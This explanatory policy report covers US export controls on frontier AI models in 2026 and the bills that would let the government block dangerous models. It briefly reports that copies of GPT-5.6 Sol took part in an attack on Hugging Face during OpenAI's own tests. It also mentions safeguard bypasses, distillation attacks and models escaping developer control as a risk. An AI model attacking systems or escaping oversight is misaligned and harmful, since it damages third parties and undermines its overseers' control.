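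### Whether the model adds serious capability

The argument for restricting a model rests on the premise that it gives attackers abilities they could not easily get elsewhere. There is good evidence that Mythos does so without safeguards, since AISI found in tests that it could complete simulated attacks that earlier models had failed to complete.

The evidence is much weaker for Fable 5, because Anthropic's comparison suggests that Amazon's bypass gave an attacker nothing that wasn't freely available elsewhere.

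Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for such cases. Under Anthropic's proposal, a bypass would score higher if it takes users further beyond what existing tools can do, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to turn into a real attack, and is easier for others to find. Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first measure. A government could require a high total score before restricting a model, but it should not leave the scoring to the company that would lose sales.

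### How long limits can work

The second premise is that limits keep the capability away from adversaries. They can do this only temporarily, because once people can download an open-weight model that does what Mythos Preview could do in April, a ban on foreign access to Mythos Preview protects very little.

If the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI found for 2025 holds, an open-weight model would match April's Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Both estimates are rough, and an open-weight model could catch up on short tasks while still failing at the longest attacks.

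A few months can help a lot if defenders use them. If Anthropic's partners found 10,000 serious flaws and software makers fixed 500 a week, they would finish in 20 weeks, before attackers had an equivalent model. At 200 a week, nearly half the flaws would remain after six months. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now the slow part, so more money for software maintenance might achieve as much as a stricter ban.

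American limits also don't apply to Chinese developers, whose models many attackers used in the autumn. Peter Girnus, a cyber security researcher quoted by Kahn, compared the June order with American restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. He said such attempts have generally failed.

### Stolen and borrowed access

A foreign intelligence service would probably not apply for a licence, since it could steal a password, buy access from a dishonest reseller or pay an American to open an account. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries from its most advanced models before June, according to Axios, so the new restrictions in Lutnick's letter fell mainly on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. A spy using an American's account would have lost access only because Anthropic cut off all users, which the letter had not required.

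Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, because a nationality check lets in an American criminal while excluding a British hospital's security team. Checks on what a customer does are more useful. Anthropic plans to expand a Cyber Verification Program that would let many more organisations use Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. However, these checks take longer, and a criminal could pose as a security company.

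A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model. In distillation, a developer collects huge numbers of another model's answers and trains its own model on them. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, describes a July bill that would let AI companies share more information about distillation attacks. Distillation is hard to stop by limiting access because the people doing it can look like ordinary customers.

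### What defenders and allies lose

The third premise, that defenders lose less than attackers, depends on the kind of limit. A staged release gives the model to chosen defenders and keeps it from most attackers. The June order took Mythos 5 away from the defenders too.

Even a staged release leaves most defenders without access. About 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need such tools. A small water company could still benefit if its software supplier had access, and Anthropic chose many of its new partners for that reason.

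Automated work stopped halfway through for developers who relied on Fable 5, and companies rushed to replace the model, in some cases with cheaper Chinese ones. Some of these companies may have become less secure, because agents built on DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack in CAISI's 2025 tests.

The order treated America's closest allies like its adversaries. On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes warned companies to prepare for frontier models within months. At the time, citizens of four of the five countries could not use Mythos 5 without an American licence. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, pointed out that the same government favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. An ally that can lose access to a model overnight also has a reason not to build its defences on that model.

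### Unclear legal standards

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One, from a 2018 law, allows controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service.

Lawyers doubted that either covered this case. When a customer abroad uses an American model over the internet, the customer receives answers but the model stays on its server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill now before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power. The firm accepts that the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on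 those grounds unprecedented.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Lutnick has withdrawn the controls, the case may end before a judge decides whether they were legal.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the ban lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A developer would need those answers to know whether its next model was at risk of a similar ban. In August, five Democratic senators still complained that the standards were opaque, according to Sen. Gillibrand's office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

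Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. The testing framework is therefore less voluntary than it looks. A company can refuse to join, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. That may make developers more cooperative, though it gives them no way to predict what will satisfy the government.

### Proposals for a legal power to block models

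Two days before the June order, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would cover companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would create a national system of oversight for frontier models (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that draft the best federal plan so far for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

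Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach, in which developers would have a duty of care, meaning an obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

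Earlier that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups had urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also wanted states to remain free to go further.

### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

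Independent evaluators would test the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for evaluators and made models harder to block. Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The payment rule would not prevent this, because a developer could still switch evaluators next time.

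The word "imminent" may be the most important limit. A model that made a biological attack slightly more likely in each of the next ten years could cause enormous harm, but the government would struggle to show that any attack was about to happen.

The Commerce Department would probably have failed this test in June, when its known evidence was a bypass that exposed flaws other models could find. Anthropic's bill would therefore have protected Anthropic from the order it had just faced, which is a reason to read the bill sceptically. A court hearing would also have required officials to produce evidence and a judge to give reasons, both of which were missing from the June order. An urgent case might need a temporary order that takes effect at once and lapses within days unless a judge renews it.

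An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's draft AI safety bill contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After days of criticism, Anthropic admitted that the part that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

### The bills of December 2026

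*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | By persuading a federal court of an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
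| FRONTIER Act, revised | By blocking a dangerous model, though without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | By refusing the approval every advanced model would need before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | By order of the commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators working inside AI companies |

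The MONITOR Act would turn the summer's informal approvals into a formal licensing system. Companies would know that they needed permission, but a slow regulator could delay useful models along with dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act avoids that delay by letting a release go ahead unless the government objects, but this requires the regulator to notice the danger in time to object.

Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. It would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, a stage that limits on customers do not cover. In late June, OpenAI was restricting outside access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but within weeks copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

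The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A model restricted today could have a downloadable equivalent well before the new evaluators started work.
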